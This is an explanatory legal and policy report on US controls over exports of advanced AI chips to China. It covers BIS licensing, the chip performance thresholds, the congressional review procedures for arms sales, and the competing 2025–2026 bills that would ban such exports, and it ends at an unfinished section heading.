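# Statutory bans on exporting advanced AI chips: Congress's power, its precedents and the alternative of licensing

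## How the United States controls exports of AI chips

A company needs an export licence from the United States government to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The licence permits it to send a controlled item abroad in a particular transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses these licences. BIS has controlled advanced AI chips since October 2022 and has changed its policy on them several times. Several bills in Congress would limit its discretion over licences. The most prominent, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would require the department to refuse every licence for the most advanced chips bound for China and certain other countries.

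The United States controls exports of AI chips through discretionary licensing, in which an agency decides for itself which sales to allow, within broad statutory aims. The alternative is a mandatory denial, a statutory command to refuse every application of a stated kind. Suppose that a cloud-computing company in Shanghai orders a thousand Blackwell processors from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. Under discretionary licensing, officials can look into the buyer and change course when the technology or the politics changes. Under a mandatory denial covering the sale, no official could license it, whatever the buyer promised or the president preferred. May Congress impose such a ban, and would it work better than leaving the choice to officials?

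As of 5 December 2026 Congress had not enacted a ban. In July Senator Jim Banks of Indiana got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That bill and two related ones began to move faster in November, after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a customer suspected of smuggling chips. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval negotiators needed to put all three into the final text, as Eastland reported for Bloomberg the next day. People familiar with the talks expected the text within days, and both chambers still had to pass it. The White House has signalled that it will support some of the measures, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s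 truce*, a Wall Street Journal report of 5 December. It is unclear how long the ban would last. Eastland described a bar on Blackwell-class sales of at least 18 months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a revised draft that would make it permanent. Exports of Nvidia's H200, one generation older than Blackwell, can still be licensed case by case, though Nvidia has stopped shipping it to China.

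### Who decides today

Congress has power over foreign commerce, but it has handed most decisions about sensitive exports to the executive branch. Weapons and military equipment fall under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 (AECA), which the State Department administers. AI chips are dual-use items, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, so they fall under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) instead.

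Under ECRA's central provision, codified in the U.S. Code as *Authority of the President*, the President "shall control" exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export takes an item out of the United States. A reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, such as from Singapore to China. An in-country transfer changes its user or its use within one foreign country, as when a company in Shenzhen resells a chip to another company there. The controls apply to foreign persons as well as Americans.

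The word "shall" requires the President to have a control system, but the President has wide discretion over what the system forbids, because that provision lists aims without naming any chip or country. The President must protect American technology from unauthorised transfer, particularly to countries that may pose a significant threat, and must also maintain American leadership in science and manufacturing and strengthen the industrial base. An official can cite the first aim to refuse a chip sale, or cite the others to allow it, arguing that foreign revenue pays for American research.

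The Secretary of Commerce administers these controls on the President's behalf, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. Under the next section of the U.S. Code, the Secretary must keep a list of controlled items and a list of dangerous foreign persons and end uses, and must require licences as appropriate. The Secretary may also attach conditions to a licence, suspend it, revoke it, or create exceptions to the licence requirement. BIS exercises these powers through the Export Administration Regulations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. The regulations include the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods and technologies with a code for each entry. A separate Entity List names foreign companies and other parties whose activities BIS considers contrary to American interests.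 Sellers need a licence to ship listed items to them.

ECRA already imposes some firm requirements. The Secretary must deny an application for any activity that would make a material contribution to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. Another provision, which PolicyRisk's *Licensing* (2026) summarises, requires denial where an export would do significant harm to the American defense industrial base. Congress must also receive 30 days' notice before BIS issues a licence for items of military value going to a government that the Secretary of State has found to support terrorism. Mandatory denial would therefore not be new to the statute. But the existing requirements apply only after an official has made a finding, such as that a contribution would be "material", and officials can reasonably disagree about such findings. A ban on all chips above a given speed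 would leave them much less to judge. The chip bills would "change who holds the pen", according to *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in Singapore's The Business Times.

### How an application moves through the government

The seller of the thousand Blackwells would file its application with BIS, giving the item, the buyer and the intended use. Under its processing rules, BIS has nine days from registration for an initial review, in which it can ask the seller for missing information, return the application, or refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Defense considers the military value of the chips, State considers relations with the destination country, and Energy considers mainly nuclear uses.

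Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in December 1995, sets the timetable and the rules for settling disagreements. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats silence as no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee for Export Policy, an interagency body whose chair comes from Commerce. The chair considers the departments' views but decides alone. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which votes, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the President. The process should take no more than 90 days.

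When Congress passed ECRA, it left this system in place but told the President to review the dispute process and report within 180 days, as PolicyRisk's *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process* (2026) notes. The licensing provision, in the U.S. Code's *Licensing*, requires that other agencies take part as appropriate, that decisions be quick, and that applicants be able to learn why the government refused them. Congress also said, in non-binding language, that most applications should take about 30 days. It forbade the government to charge any fee in connection with an application, a clause that became contentious once the Trump administration tied H200 sales to a 25 per cent payment.

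Commerce therefore has a strong position in any single case, but the President makes the final decision. A refusal by the Defense Department does not stop a sale if the officials above it disagree. If denial were mandatory, the committees would argue only about whether a particular chip falls inside the definition.

### How the rules measure a chip

Entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List defines AI chips numerically. In October 2023, BIS rewrote the entry into two simpler paragraphs, .a and .b, in a Federal Register rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Both paragraphs use the same two quantities.

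Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing power:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step in a neural network's arithmetic. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores, and a chip that can work at several bit lengths gets its highest score.

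Performance density relates that power to the size of the chip:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable die area, in square millimetres, includes the area of logic dies with modern non-planar transistors.

In BIS's worked example in the technical notes (Federal Register, January 2025), a chip reaches a TPP of 4800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying speed by bit length puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slower, higher-precision arithmetic on one scale.

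An invented chip shows why BIS wanted the second quantity. Let the chip perform 200 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second at 16 bits, on a die of 800 square millimetres. Its TPP is 2 × 200 × 16 = 6400, and its performance density is 6400 ÷ 800 = 8. Now let the manufacturer cut the design into four small chips, each with a quarter of the speed and a quarter of the area. Each has a TPP of only 1600, well under 4800, and a buyer who wires four of them together gets back most of the original machine. The density of each small chip, though, is 1600 ÷ 200, which is still 8. The thresholds of 3A090 catch it:

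| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| .a | 4800 or more | any |
| .a | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| .b | 2400 or more, but under 4800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| .b | 1600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

The H200 and the Blackwell data-centre chips fall under paragraph .a. The entry excludes chips with a TPP below 4800 unless they are designed or marketed for data centres, so most gaming hardware is not covered. The fastest gaming cards exceed that figure and need a licence or one of two exceptions, one of which requires the seller to notify BIS before shipping to certain destinations. A third paragraph, .c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, when it is sold separately.

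Contract manufacturers have a particular difficulty applying the entry because they may not know what a customer's design will become. Since January 2025 they have had to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. One way to lift the presumption is for an approved company to confirm that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors.

The two quantities leave out things that matter to buyers, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips for China around the rules then in force. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the sequence. The 2022 rule also depended on how fast chips exchange data with each other, so Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. BIS responded with the 2023 thresholds. Nvidia then offered the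 H20, which had fewer computing cores but kept the very fast memory that a company needs to run a finished AI model. TPP does not measure memory speed. In 2025, BIS told Nvidia to apply for a licence for the H20. It could act within months because it sets the thresholds itself and can add to them without going to Congress.

### Where the rules reach

The Export Administration Regulations sort countries into groups. The most important group for AI chips is D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS usually writes "Macau or Country Group D:5" because the regulations treat Macau separately from the rest of China. In February 2025 the Federal Register (2025) recorded a worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the second Trump administration rescinded that spring.

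The chip rules also cover companies "wherever located" if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). A Singapore subsidiary of the Shanghai company would therefore need the same licence as its parent. Chinese developers could long use restricted chips without receiving any, by renting access to them in someone else's overseas data centre. The Commerce Department did not act against this until 16 November 2026, when it issued an interim rule.

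Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make them, so a chip could go from Taiwan to Shanghai without entering the United States. Two rules let the United States control such a chip. Under the *de minimis* rule, BIS controls a foreign-made item that contains more than a minimal share of American content. The foreign direct product rule goes further and covers items that a foreign factory makes with certain American technology, software or equipment, even if the items contain nothing American. BIS widened this rule in 2020 to stop foreign factories from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and again in 2024. Since nearly every advanced chip factory depends on some American tools or software, the rule covers most of the world's advanced chips, including many that no American company designed.

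A licence requirement obliges an exporter only to apply for permission. BIS decides whether to grant it under a review policy that BIS also writes. BIS used to apply a presumption of denial to the H200 and similar chips going to Macau or a D:5 country, which means that it normally refused. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers regarded this as "effectively barring" exports. On 15 January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption, for such chips going to China and Macau, with case-by-case review, in which officials judge each application on its facts. Blackwell chips exceed the new policy's technical limits, so an application to export the thousand Blackwells to Shanghai would still be subject to a presumption of denial. Because that presumption rests on a regulation, BIS could raise the limits with another rule, as it did for the H200, without a vote in Congress.

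## From licensing discretion to outright ban

A presumption of denial and a statutory ban can lead to the same refusal, but they differ in who could later reverse it and how hard that would be. At least eight degrees of restriction lie between a free sale and an absolute ban. An American seller's application to ship 10,000 H200 chips to a cloud-computing company in China can illustrate all of them.

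### The degrees of restriction

| Degree | Who decides | Finding needed | Who can change the rule, and how fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No licence needed | The seller | None | BIS, by regulation, in weeks |
| Presumption of approval | BIS and the reviewing departments | A reason to refuse | BIS, by regulation, in weeks |
| Case-by-case review | BIS and the reviewing departments | A judgment on the facts | BIS, by regulation, in weeks |
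| Presumption of denial | BIS and the reviewing departments | A reason to make an exception | BIS, by regulation, in weeks |
| Licence only after certification | A named official, then BIS | Whatever the official must certify | Congress, if a statute imposes the requirement; otherwise BIS |
| Notice to Congress with a chance to block | BIS, unless Congress enacts a law in time | None beyond BIS's own | Congress, by a new law, usually in months or years |
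| Mandatory denial with a waiver | The President or another named official | The finding in the waiver clause | Congress, by a new law; the official can waive the ban in a day |
| Mandatory denial without a waiver | Nobody, once the sale fits the definition | Only that the chip and destination fit | Congress, by a new law, usually in months or years |

Where the rules require no licence, the seller decides whether to make the sale, though it must still check that the cloud company is not on the Entity List.

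The same officials decide whether to grant a licence under a presumption of approval, case-by-case review or a presumption of denial, but each policy gives them a different starting point. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to, such as evidence that the cloud company works for the Chinese military. BIS applied a presumption of denial to H200 sales to China until January 2026 and has reviewed them case by case since then.

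BIS can quickly move an application from one of these policies to another. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would allow H200 sales, and BIS relaxed its H200 policy the next month. A seller with no realistic hope of shipping the 10,000 chips in early December could have applied in late January with some chance of success. The administration also announced a ban on the weaker H20 in April 2025 and reversed it a few months later, as the former State Department lawyer Khawam recounts in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026).

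A certification requirement means that an official must sign a stated finding before a licence is issued. For the 10,000 H200s, the Secretary of Commerce might have to certify that the chips would not improve China's military capabilities. How much this restricts sales depends on the wording and on who signs. A Secretary who favours the sale may sign readily, but investigators can later compare the finding with what happened to the chips. Sellers can also be required to certify facts, as under the current H200 rule, where they must attest that their Chinese customers check who is using the chips. Seller certification leaves the decision with BIS and adds to what the seller must prove.

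Under a notice requirement, BIS would tell Congress that it had decided to approve the sale of the 10,000 chips, then wait. It would issue the licence unless Congress enacted a law blocking the sale before the waiting period ended. The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that a House committee passed in January 2026 would apply this process to the H200.

Under mandatory denial with a waiver, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to refuse the license application, but the President could lift the ban by making a finding specified in the statute. The ban on munitions sales to state sponsors of terrorism in section 40 of the Arms Export Control Act works this way. The President may waive it only after notifying Congress and finding the transaction "essential to the national security interests of the United States". For a sale of 10,000 commercial processors, that standard would be harder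 to meet than a requirement to find the sale useful.

The January text of the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban exports of Blackwell-class chips to China and provide no waiver, so the President could not approve a shipment even as part of a trade agreement with Beijing.

The scale ranks controls by how hard it is to change whether an export is allowed, not by how many chips they stop. A strict presumption of denial may stop more chips than a ban that the President waives every month. The degrees can also be combined. For example, exporting the 10,000 H200s could require case-by-case review, attestations from the seller and notice to Congress.

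### A duty to refuse, a prohibition and a freeze

People use the phrase "chip ban" for three different legal commands, which bind different people.

Mandatory denial places a duty on officials. The seller may still apply to ship the 10,000 H200s, but BIS must refuse. Congress does not need to create a new offence, because shipping without a licence is already one under the existing rules. However, the duty to refuse has no effect if the seller does not need a licence, and ECRA lets the Secretary create exceptions to the licence requirement. To stop the shipments reliably, Congress has to write both the licence requirement and the duty to refuse into the statute.

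A direct prohibition binds exporters. It forbids anyone to send the chips to China, and sellers cannot apply to an agency for permission. Congress has to specify who and what the prohibition covers, including chips from foreign factories. A law that instead requires BIS to refuse license applications can rely on the agency's existing rules about foreign-made items, but it depends on BIS keeping those rules in place.

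A freeze orders BIS, which writes the regulations, to leave existing restrictions unchanged for a time. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) says the SAFE Chips Act, which Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced in December 2025, would extend existing restrictions for more than two years. The effect of a freeze depends on the rules in force when it starts. If one had begun in early December 2025, the H200 would have stayed under a presumption of denial, although BIS could still have granted an exceptional licence for the 10,000 chips. A freeze beginning today would keep the H200 under case-by-case review, even if a later administration wanted to restore the presumption of denial, unless Congress worded the freeze to forbid only loosening the rules.

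Bills can combine these commands. According to Khawam, the January text of the AI OVERWATCH Act requires officials to refuse applications for restricted chips. It also bars them from changing the thresholds that define those chips for at least 24 months. Without that freeze, officials could refuse every application for a "restricted" chip and still allow the export of a Blackwell by changing the thresholds so that it no longer counted as restricted.

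### Notice and waiting under the Arms Export Control Act

Congress devised notice-and-block review for weapons. Section 36 of the AECA (*Reports and certifications to Congress on military exports* in the U.S. Code) covers both U.S. government sales to foreign governments and private companies' sales under State Department licences. It does not cover AI chips, but a chipmaker's application most resembles a private arms sale.

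For most countries, the President must notify Congress before the government licenses a private sale of major defense equipment worth $14 million or more, or of other defense articles or services worth $50 million or more. The government must then wait at least 30 calendar days before issuing the licence. For NATO and its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand, the wait is 15 days and the thresholds rise to $25 million and $100 million. The threshold for firearms is $1 million. The waiting period continues during a congressional recess, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). If chips came under the same rule, the order for 10,000 H200s would reach the $50 million threshold at $5,000 a chip, far below the market price.

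The notice goes to the Speaker of the House, the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The statute calls it a certification, but for most private sales it mainly lists the destination, the value, a description of the goods and any side agreement to buy goods from the customer's country in return. The committees can ask for more, including an analysis of the effect on arms control. The President does not generally have to find that the sale is safe, but notices of sales to Middle Eastern countries other than Israel must include a determination that the sale will not harm Israel's military advantage over its neighbours.

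To block the sale, Congress must enact a joint resolution, which both houses pass in identical form and send to the President like any other bill. Suppose the AECA's procedures applied to the 10,000 H200s, the administration gave notice on 1 March, and a senator introduced a resolution against the sale the next day. The Senate committee would have ten calendar days to report on it. If it did not, any senator who favoured the resolution could move on 12 March to remove it from the committee, with debate on that motion limited to one hour. The full Senate could not amend the resolution and could debate it for no more than ten hours, so opponents could not filibuster it.

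The AECA gives House members no equivalent way to force a resolution out of the Foreign Affairs Committee, though a resolution gets priority on the floor once the committee has reported it. Both houses and the President would have to finish by 31 March, and the Constitution gives the President ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. After that date BIS could issue the licence. Until the chips reached the buyer, Congress could still pass an ordinary law to stop the shipment, but it would no longer have a waiting period in which to act.

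The President can also skip the wait by stating, with a detailed justification, that an emergency requires the sale in the national security interests of the United States. Secretaries of State have used this power under administrations of both parties. Mike Pompeo used it in May 2019 for 22 transfers to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Antony Blinken used it for Ukraine and Israel, and in March 2026 alone Marco Rubio used it for sales to Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait. A similar clause in a chip statute would let the President release the 10,000 H200s on the day of the notice.

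### Holds by committee leaders

Much of the bargaining takes place before the formal notice. The Congressional Research Service traces the practice of early notice to a February 1976 letter in which the Defense Department promised Congress advance warning of large arms sales. Since 2012 the State Department has used a "tiered review", in which it tells the committees about a proposed sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer. Committee staff can then ask for classified briefings and raise objections in private, which spares the foreign government a public dispute.

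A dissatisfied chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee can place a "hold" on the sale. The State Department then generally waits to send the formal notice until the two sides have settled the matter. A committee chair might hold the sale of the 10,000 H200s until BIS cut the number of chips or found a buyer with weaker military ties. Khawam explains that executive officials tolerate holds because they want to avoid public defeats and give Congress no reason to tighten the statute.

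But no statute makes a hold binding. The department's inspector general found in 2020 that the department may proceed despite one. In February 2025, the Trump administration formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel over a committee hold, and members who objected had no remedy except a joint resolution. Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for AI chips, because the AI OVERWATCH Act is meant to constrain an administration that opposes its policy. If Khawam is right, members of Congress would have to rely mainly on the formal vote.

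### Three hundred resolutions

Members of Congress introduced 298 resolutions of disapproval between 1974 and November 2024, but none permanently stopped a sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The only one that became law led President Reagan to postpone a large sale to Jordan until at least early 1986.

Members of Congress have kept trying to block arms sales. A senator introduced a resolution on arms for Israel in February 2025, but the Senate voted 83 to 15 against taking it up (PolicySoup, *S.J. Res. 26 (119th)*). Bloomberg Government's *Block Military Equipment Sales to Israel* (2026) describes two more resolutions, from April 2026, which sought to block sales to Israel of $295 million worth of bulldozers and 12,000 heavy bombs. Rubio had already invoked the emergency power for both types of equipment.

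The closest contest came in 1986, after Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia Sidewinder, Harpoon and Stinger missiles. The Senate voted 73 to 22 to block the sale, and the House passed its own version by 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution and promised the same day to leave out the Stingers, the small anti-aircraft missiles that were most controversial. The Senate's attempt to override him failed by one vote, with 66 in favor and 34 against, and the other missiles went to Saudi Arabia.

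In 2019 majorities in both houses opposed some of Pompeo's emergency sales but fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 transfers, and the House passed three of them by margins of just under 50 votes. President Trump vetoed those three. The most successful override attempt in the Senate got 46 votes to 41.

Congress achieved more than the count of 298 failures suggests. Its opposition got the Stingers removed in 1986. In 1981 Reagan made written commitments about radar aircraft for Saudi Arabia to win over the Senate, and Congress later required him to certify before delivery that those commitments had been met. After members objected in 2016 to financing Pakistan's purchase of eight F-16 fighters with American aid, the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, and the offer lapsed. Presidents may also have held back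 sales that they expected Congress to fight, which a count of resolutions cannot measure. But Congress's influence depended on the President being willing to bargain. A President determined to send the 10,000 H200s to China could be fairly confident that the vote would not block the export.

### Why Congress cannot veto a sale alone

Congress originally gave itself a much stronger tool. Under a 1974 amendment, it could stop an arms sale by concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house and does not go to the President. The Supreme Court made that procedure untenable in a 1983 immigration case.

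Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan citizen, had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. The immigration service suspended his deportation under authority Congress had given the Attorney General. The same statute let either house of Congress cancel a suspension. In 1975, after a committee had reviewed 340 cases, the House canceled the suspensions of Chadha and five others without a recorded vote.

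In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House could not, on its own, cancel the Attorney General's decision to let Chadha stay in the country. The majority reasoned that the House's action was legislative because it changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress. Chadha would have to leave, and the Attorney General would have to deport him. The Constitution requires both houses to pass legislation and present it to the President, whose veto can be overridden only by a two-thirds vote in each house. It lists a few exceptions, such as the Senate's power to confirm appointments, but cancelling an official's decision is not among them. Once Congress has delegated a decision, it must therefore abide by the delegation until that delegation is "legislatively altered or revoked".

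*Chadha* concerned a veto by one house, while the arms sales procedure required both. The ruling still applied to that procedure, because a concurrent resolution never reached the President. In dissent, Justice Byron White warned that the ruling would invalidate nearly 200 statutory provisions, and argued that Congress had come to rely on them to hold agencies to account. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win, but on the narrower ground that the House had wrongly acted as a court in judging six individuals. The majority chose the broad rule, and in February 1986 Congress rewrote section 36 to require a joint resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) attributes the change to *Chadha*.

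Under the ruling, Congress could not reserve a power to cancel the licence for the 10,000 H200s by a vote of the House, or even of both houses, without sending the measure to the President. By the same reasoning, it could not make a committee chair's hold legally binding. It can still require a report and make BIS wait. The Court noted that the Attorney General would still report suspended deportations to Congress, which could pass a bill against them during the waiting period. But if Congress tries to stop a sale that the President wants, it must expect a veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in each house to override.

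*Chadha* explains only part of this record. Before 1986 Congress could block a sale with simple majorities, but none of the 171 concurrent resolutions that members introduced passed both houses. The closest was the 1981 resolution to stop the sale of radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia, which the House approved by 301 to 111 and the Senate rejected by 48 to 52. Members often hesitate to overturn a deal that a President has already made with a foreign government.

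### How a ban reverses the burden

If Congress does nothing, BIS issues the licence under notice-and-block review but must refuse it under mandatory denial without a waiver. A ban therefore requires the supporters of a sale, rather than its opponents, to get a law passed. The table shows the votes needed in the case of the 10,000 H200s, assuming that every member votes and that the President wants the sale.

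| | Notice and block | Mandatory denial without a waiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result if Congress does nothing | BIS can issue the licence | BIS must refuse it |
| Who needs a new law | Opponents of the sale | The President and other supporters |
| Votes they need | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, to override a veto | 218 in the House and, in practice, 60 in the Senate |
| Votes that can defeat them | 146 in the House or 34 in the Senate | 218 in the House or, in practice, 41 in the Senate |

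Under the Senate's ordinary rules, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. The Arms Export Control Act exempts resolutions that block a sale from this requirement, but a bill to permit a sale would still need 60 votes unless Congress exempted it too. House leaders could also stop the bill by never scheduling a vote.

The 1986 Saudi missile sale shows how much the choice between review and a ban can matter. In the first votes, only 22 senators and 62 representatives sided with Reagan. Under notice-and-block review he could still save the sale, because after dropping the Stingers he needed only 34 senators to sustain his veto. If a statute had already banned the sale, he would have needed majorities in both chambers to allow it, and the Sidewinders and Harpoons would almost certainly not have been sold.

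The same inertia would keep a ban in place after it had outlived its purpose. If Chinese companies began making chips as good as the H200 in large numbers, the reason for refusing the 10,000 chips might largely disappear, but BIS would have to keep refusing until Congress acted. Khawam makes this argument for extending notice-and-block review to the most advanced chips. A review procedure can remain useful as technology changes because it does not settle in advance whether an export is allowed.

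The President is in a strong position only before a ban is enacted, when he can veto it and force its supporters to find two-thirds of each house. This is one reason to attach a ban to the annual defense bill, since the President would have to veto the whole bill to block the ban. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. A later President who wanted to allow chip sales could likewise ask Congress to put a repeal into the next defense bill.

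A time limit would also weaken the reversal. If the ban on Blackwell-class chips lasted only the 18 months that Eastland gives as the minimum, its supporters would have to pass another law to extend it. Otherwise, BIS would regain its discretion to set review policy when the ban expired.

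## What the chip bills would forbid

Members of Congress have written several versions of the ban, which would treat the sale of the 10,000 H200s differently. The SAFE Chips Act and the RESTRICT Act would make BIS refuse the sale. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make BIS refuse it temporarily, then allow a licence after notice to Congress. Its firm ban would cover only faster and newer chips. Each bill would add its own section 1758A to ECRA, so the three are alternatives. Negotiators had not published the final defense bill by 5 December 2026, so the best evidence of its contents is two AI OVERWATCH texts from April and June, along with press accounts of later changes.

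### From GAIN AI to AI OVERWATCH

The push for a statute began with a milder measure, the GAIN AI Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren offered in September 2025 as an amendment to that year's defense bill (Congressional Record, *SA 3714*, 2025). It would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under an arms embargo. A seller could have lost a Chinese sale while American buyers were waiting, but could have made it once supply caught up.

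David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged senators to remove the provision, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). The Senate kept it and passed the defense bill 77 to 20 in October, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported. But House and Senate negotiators left it out of the compromise text they released on 7 December, as Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) notes. Eastland attributes the removal to lobbying that Nvidia led and the White House backed.

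Members of both parties introduced three firmer bills in December 2025. On 4 December, three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Ricketts and Coons, introduced the SAFE Chips Act. On 18 December, after Trump had announced the H200 sales, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the RESTRICT Act with 13 Democratic cosponsors. The same day, Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act with six Republican cosponsors.

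The committee approved Mast's bill by 42 to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The vote came during a public quarrel among Republicans, in which Sacks endorsed a post claiming that the bill limited Trump's authority. The activist Laura Loomer argued that a Democratic House could use it to "greenlight" sales to China, according to Newsmax. Loomer misreads the bill, which lets Congress block a licence but gives it no new power to approve one.

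Banks and Warren followed on 30 April with S. 4456, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). In late June Mast offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the House defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed its defense bill without comparable provisions, so negotiators had to take them from the Senate's version. By November the White House had contributed language on overseas data centres without endorsing the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

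### Two outright bans

The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would make the Secretary of Commerce require a licence for any advanced chip going to a "foreign adversary country" and deny every application. The bill includes no waiver and no end date.

The bill defines an advanced chip in two ways. The first covers chips listed in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, computers containing them listed in entry 4A090, and anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". The second sets numerical thresholds, including a TPP of 4,800. If BIS rewrote entry 3A090 to exclude the H200, the chip would still exceed the thresholds in the statute, and BIS would still have to refuse its export.

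The SAFE Chips Act also adds limits that 3A090 lacks. A chip is advanced if its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to and from its memory, reaches 4,100 gigabytes per second. It is also advanced if its interconnect bandwidth, the speed of its connections to other chips, reaches 1,100, or if the two figures add up to 5,000. These limits appear to sit just above the figures for the H20, the chip with fast memory that Nvidia designed for China. Nvidia lists 4,000 gigabytes per second for the H20's memory and 900 for its NVLink connections to other chips, a total of 4,900. A strict official could still try to treat the H20 as advanced by counting its PCIe connection, which links it to the rest of the computer and carries another 128 gigabytes per second. That would bring the total to 5,028. The bill does not define interconnect bandwidth closely enough to settle whether PCIe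 counts.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *RESTRICT Act* (2025) identifies the data-centre chips and computers it covers by their classification on the Commerce Control List on 1 January 2025, without numerical thresholds. It also covers functional equivalents. Because that date is fixed, later changes to the list would not shrink the ban, but officials and courts would have to decide whether each new design was "substantially similar" to an old one.

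The RESTRICT Act also has a gap. One subsection requires a licence for chips going to any country in Country Group D, which includes China and much of the Middle East. The next orders BIS to deny a licence to any company with a Chinese parent. If the Shanghai cloud company orders H200s through its subsidiary in Singapore, which is outside Group D, BIS must deny "a license", but the Act itself does not require one for that shipment. The sale is blocked only as long as BIS's own regulations require a licence for Chinese-owned companies abroad. The SAFE Chips Act avoids this problem by applying both the licence requirement and the duty to deny to the same list of buyers.

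Neither bill cancels licences that BIS has already issued, so they would remain valid unless BIS revoked them. This would have mattered little in December 2025, but by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues. None of the chips had shipped by then.

### The two tiers of the AI OVERWATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), as Mast introduced it in December, had a single category of covered chips. After a temporary freeze, BIS could license any of them, including Blackwells, if it notified Congress and Congress did not block the sale. The version the committee approved in January added the mandatory denial for the most advanced chips. S. 4456 and Mast's June amendment have both tiers in almost the same words.

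The lower tier, covered chips, includes everything in entries 3A090 and 4A090 and close equivalents, and repeats the main numerical thresholds of 3A090. It also includes any data-centre chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, an interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a total of at least 1,700. The H20 easily qualifies. Both tiers exclude chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, as well as central processing units, the general-purpose chips that run most ordinary software.

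A covered chip moves to the upper tier and becomes a restricted chip if it meets any of these tests:

| When the chip first went on the market | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any time | 21,000 or more | any |
| Any time | 1,600 or more | 21 or more |
| After 1 January 2026 | 4,800 or more | any |
| After 1 January 2026 | 2,400 or more | 1.6 or more |
| After 1 January 2026 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more |

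For restricted chips, BIS "shall deny all licenses" to buyers in, or with a parent company in, a country of concern.

The bill leaves BIS freer to tighten the lower tier than to loosen it. Its reference to entry 3A090 carries no date, so a chip that BIS adds to the entry would seem to become covered at once. A chip that BIS removes would stay covered if it exceeded the statutory thresholds. BIS also could not avoid those thresholds by changing how it computes TPP, because the bill fixes the method as it stood on 1 January 2026.

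### Which chips fall on which side

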